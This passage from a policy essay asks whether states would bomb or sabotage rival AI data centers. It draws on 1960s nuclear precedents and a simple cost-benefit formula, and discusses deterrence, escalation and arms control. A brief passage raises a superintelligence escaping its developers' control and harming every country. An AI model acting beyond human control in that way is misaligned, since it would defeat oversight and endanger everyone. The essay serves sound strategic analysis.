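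A strike on data centers would also disrupt ordinary life more than a strike on Lanzhou would have. In the same RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe that nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche and has visible infrastructure, while civilian and military uses of AI are often identical. A country whose data centers were attacked as a weapons program could therefore truthfully say they were part of its economy.

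### How much a few months are worth

No estimate of how long an attack would delay an AI program is as well supported as Robert Johnson's estimate of four or five years for China's nuclear program. Delaney counts an attack as effective if it causes a delay of at least six months. He expects nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere to cause delays of years, but setting them off would be an act of nuclear war.

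In 1964, even a five-year delay to China's nuclear program seemed too short to justify a strike. The United States already had thousands of warheads, so a delay would only put off the day when China had a few. AI could be different because the attacker may be in the race too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States is eight months ahead of China and a Chinese attack sets the American program back by a year. China would then be four months ahead. If the country that gets there first keeps its advantage for good, a delay much shorter than five years could decide which country that is.

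The United States would see this too, and would have strong reason to attack Chinese data centers in return. Delaney thinks China would probably provoke escalation if it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. To make the attack look defensive, China would have to limit its own program too, and then it would no longer gain a lead. So the victim is least likely to accept a short delay in the one case where that delay is very valuable to the attacker.

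In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash judge a preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms. They consider two possible motives, securing the advantages of AGI for oneself and denying them to a rival. The nuclear record is only a partial guide to the first. The United States did not attack to preserve its monopoly in the 1940s, but it also lacked the means to win quickly, and a country with AGI might believe it had them.

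### Where the comparison with 1969 holds

The Soviet threats of 1969 are the closest precedent in one respect, because both the Soviet Union and China had nuclear weapons. In 1950 the Soviet Union had only a few bombs, and in 1963 China had none. A planner in Washington or Beijing who considered bombing the other's data centers would have to ask, as Soviet officials did, how a nuclear-armed country would respond to the bombing of its most prized installations.

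The prospect of retaliation is more frightening now than it was in 1969. Most Soviet military specialists then thought a first strike would leave China unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but nobody could assume that of either country today. A raid on China's nuclear facilities in 1969 would at least have slowed the growth of its arsenal, whereas bombing a data center would leave the target's existing warheads intact.

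An American strike on China's AI program would still risk conventional retaliation, though not the kind of land war that Soviet leaders feared, since the United States and China do not share a border. China would be more likely to respond with cyberattacks, missiles or a move against Taiwan. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon notes that American forces in the western Pacific are already badly exposed to Chinese missiles.

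The demands would differ too. China could agree to border talks without giving up much, but a government that used threats to stop a rival's AI program would be asking the rival to give up something it might consider essential to its economy and defense.

The risk of accidental escalation does apply to attacks on an AI program. Soviet threats led Lin Biao to put China's missiles on alert, which nobody in Moscow wanted. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, the security analyst Sam Winter-Levy warned that anything resembling a cyberattack on nuclear command systems could set off a spiral of escalation. An attacker might intend only to damage a training run, but the victim, seeing intruders in several networks at once, might fear that its missiles were the target.

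The history of restraint offers the least reassurance about covert sabotage. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that a large strike would be obvious, but a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination might never be traced. Threats of retaliation work poorly against an unknown attacker. In the simple test for a preventive strike, secrecy lowers both the risk of war, q, and the political cost, C.

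Covert sabotage usually delays a program less than an open strike would. Ruining one training run might delay the program by only weeks, so a saboteur would have to attack repeatedly to gain half a year, which would be hard to keep secret. The most plausible result is a long series of small attacks that each look safe. The nuclear cases offer little evidence about how such a series would end.

### Partners and treaties

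Kennedy wanted Soviet help because it might have kept a strike on China from growing into a war. There is no obvious third country that could do the same for a strike on Chinese or American AI. Russia could join one side, but it could not keep the other from retaliating. The target's own cooperation would reduce the danger most, so an agreement is the natural alternative to an attack.

According to CNAS, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June, Ferguson (2026) still saw little sign of an arms control agreement and argued for a new détente based on such an agreement. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war in favor of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

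Arms control would be difficult for the same reason as targeting. Different uses of AI are hard to tell apart, so inspectors would have to look deep into ordinary business and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies instead form a kind of cartel and enforce standards that make military systems recognizable. Delaney thinks research on verification is worth doing regardless of MAIM's merits. He is surely right, since without verification either side would have a reason to cheat first.

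A ban backed by force would work very differently depending on which country defied it. If the United States and China both joined, they could probably compel a weaker country to comply, which is roughly what Averell Harriman hoped in 1963 that Washington and Moscow could do to China. If one of the two refused to join, or joined and cheated, the other would be considering an attack on a nuclear-armed great power. The treaty would make the attack easier to justify, lowering C, but it would do little to reduce the chance of a war or the harm it would cause.

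### Could a country live with a rival's superintelligence?

Robert Johnson changed the American debate in 1963 by asking what China could do with a bomb. Fearon asks the same about AGI, in which he includes superintelligence, and concludes that it would probably not let its owner conquer or dominate a country with well-protected nuclear weapons.

In his account, nuclear weapons changed contests between great powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country that cares more can therefore win. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet the United States has not been able to make it give up its bombs. A country made enormously richer by AI would face the same limit in coercing a nuclear-armed rival.

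To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defense. Fearon doubts that AI could provide either. A first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right at the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. The other side could add decoys, move its weapons at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Even if missile defense were perfect, the other side could smuggle in small nuclear devices or send them by sea. Fearon therefore sees no case for preemptive attacks on AI projects, and worries more that AI will help small groups make biological weapons.

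Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reach a similar conclusion in the 80,000 Hours interview. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean for submarines so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be fatal. China and Russia also move missiles on trucks, which can be hidden in tunnels and under bridges. Even a successful attack on the enemy's leaders might not prevent retaliation, because British submarine commanders, for example, carry sealed letters that may contain orders to fire back.

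They do not claim certainty. Some strategists think that destroying 90 percent of an enemy's weapons would be useful even if the rest got through, and a government that believes this may find AI more tempting. Winter-Levy also writes that if AI improved faster than other countries could adapt, those countries could be vulnerable for a time, and they might not know it if the improvement was only in software that analyzes existing intelligence. This is the closing window of preventive war theory, except that the weaker side cannot see when it closes.

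Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. The winner may win more proxy wars, and the loser may no longer be able to police distant regions, but the loser can still defend its own territory. If deterrence does not survive, countries that expect to lose it will take desperate measures, such as building systems that launch missiles automatically. So the belief that AI will end deterrence would make a strike on an AI project more attractive, but it would also make the target far more dangerous to attack.

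The developers of a superintelligence might lose control of it, and the system could then harm every country, whatever its makers intended. The nuclear cases had no parallel to this danger. The caution of Chinese leaders reassured Robert Johnson, but a cautious government could still lose control of its AI. Rivals therefore have a reason to fear each other's projects even when relations are good, and a shared interest in slowing down that Washington and Beijing did not have in 1964.

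Chinese leaders may not see the matter in these terms. CNAS finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but does not guide China's AI researchers the way it guides those in Silicon Valley. If Beijing does not expect American superintelligence to be decisive, it has little reason to attack, and Delaney's first claim fails. But Beijing could change its mind suddenly and have little time to think.

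### If the advantage would last forever

A supporter of MAIM could accept nearly all of this and still argue that the nuclear cases are misleading. China's bomb in 1964 was bad for the United States but did not threaten American independence. If one country's superintelligence would bring permanent dominance, or kill everyone, a strike could prevent far more harm than anything Kennedy or Brezhnev faced. Leaders who would not strike over a few warheads might therefore do so to stop a superintelligence.

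The reply changes the arithmetic. A permanent loss does not build up year by year, so the gain from a strike is better written as r × H, where H is the harm of lasting domination and r is how much the strike lowers its chance. A strike then pays only if

r × H > q × W + C

Suppose, again with invented numbers and ignoring political damage, that domination would be half as bad as a nuclear war. A rival left alone has a 50 percent chance of achieving domination, and an attack would cut that chance by a fifth, to 40 percent. The attack would be worthwhile as long as the chance of nuclear war was below 5 percent. The limit was about one in 300 in the earlier example of an ordinary strike on a major power.

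If Fearon is right, the chance of domination is much smaller. If it were 5 percent instead of 50, the same attack would lower it by only one percentage point, and the acceptable risk of war would fall to one in 200. The acceptable risk therefore depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to overcome nuclear deterrence, which nobody can measure. The case for an attack also requires r to be positive. An attack could make the worst outcome more likely if it led the rival to hide its program, abandon safety precautions and seek revenge.

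People who fear loss of control may reach a different answer with the same formula. Delaney notes that if researchers almost certainly cannot make superintelligence safe without a long pause, then forcing a slowdown may be worth some risk of escalation. This is Yudkowsky's position. It is consistent, but it implies that an attack that gained only six months would be of little use unless an agreement followed.

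Winter-Levy answers the argument about dominance by pointing out that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to impose its will on the Soviet Union. He notes that American leaders did not want another war or to look like the aggressor, and that they thought the public would not tolerate a nuclear attack. He adds that overwhelming technological superiority did not bring the United States victory in Vietnam or over the Taliban.

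The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s, which is good evidence that power does not automatically turn into control. It is weaker evidence of self-restraint, because an attack would have been ruinous anyway. A Chinese leader could therefore learn little from it about how the United States would behave with a real and lasting monopoly. The argument from second-strike forces is stronger because it does not depend on trusting American intentions.

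Leaders may act before anyone has examined either argument closely. Kennedy called a nuclear-armed China "intolerable" in January 1963, before Robert Johnson had studied what a Chinese bomb would change. Johnson later concluded that the United States could probably manage the danger. Analysis does not always calm people, as NSC-68 showed in 1950. But an exercise like the one Stokes recommends will be more useful if participants examine what a rival could do with advanced AI against a country that still has its submarines before they consider which buildings to bomb.
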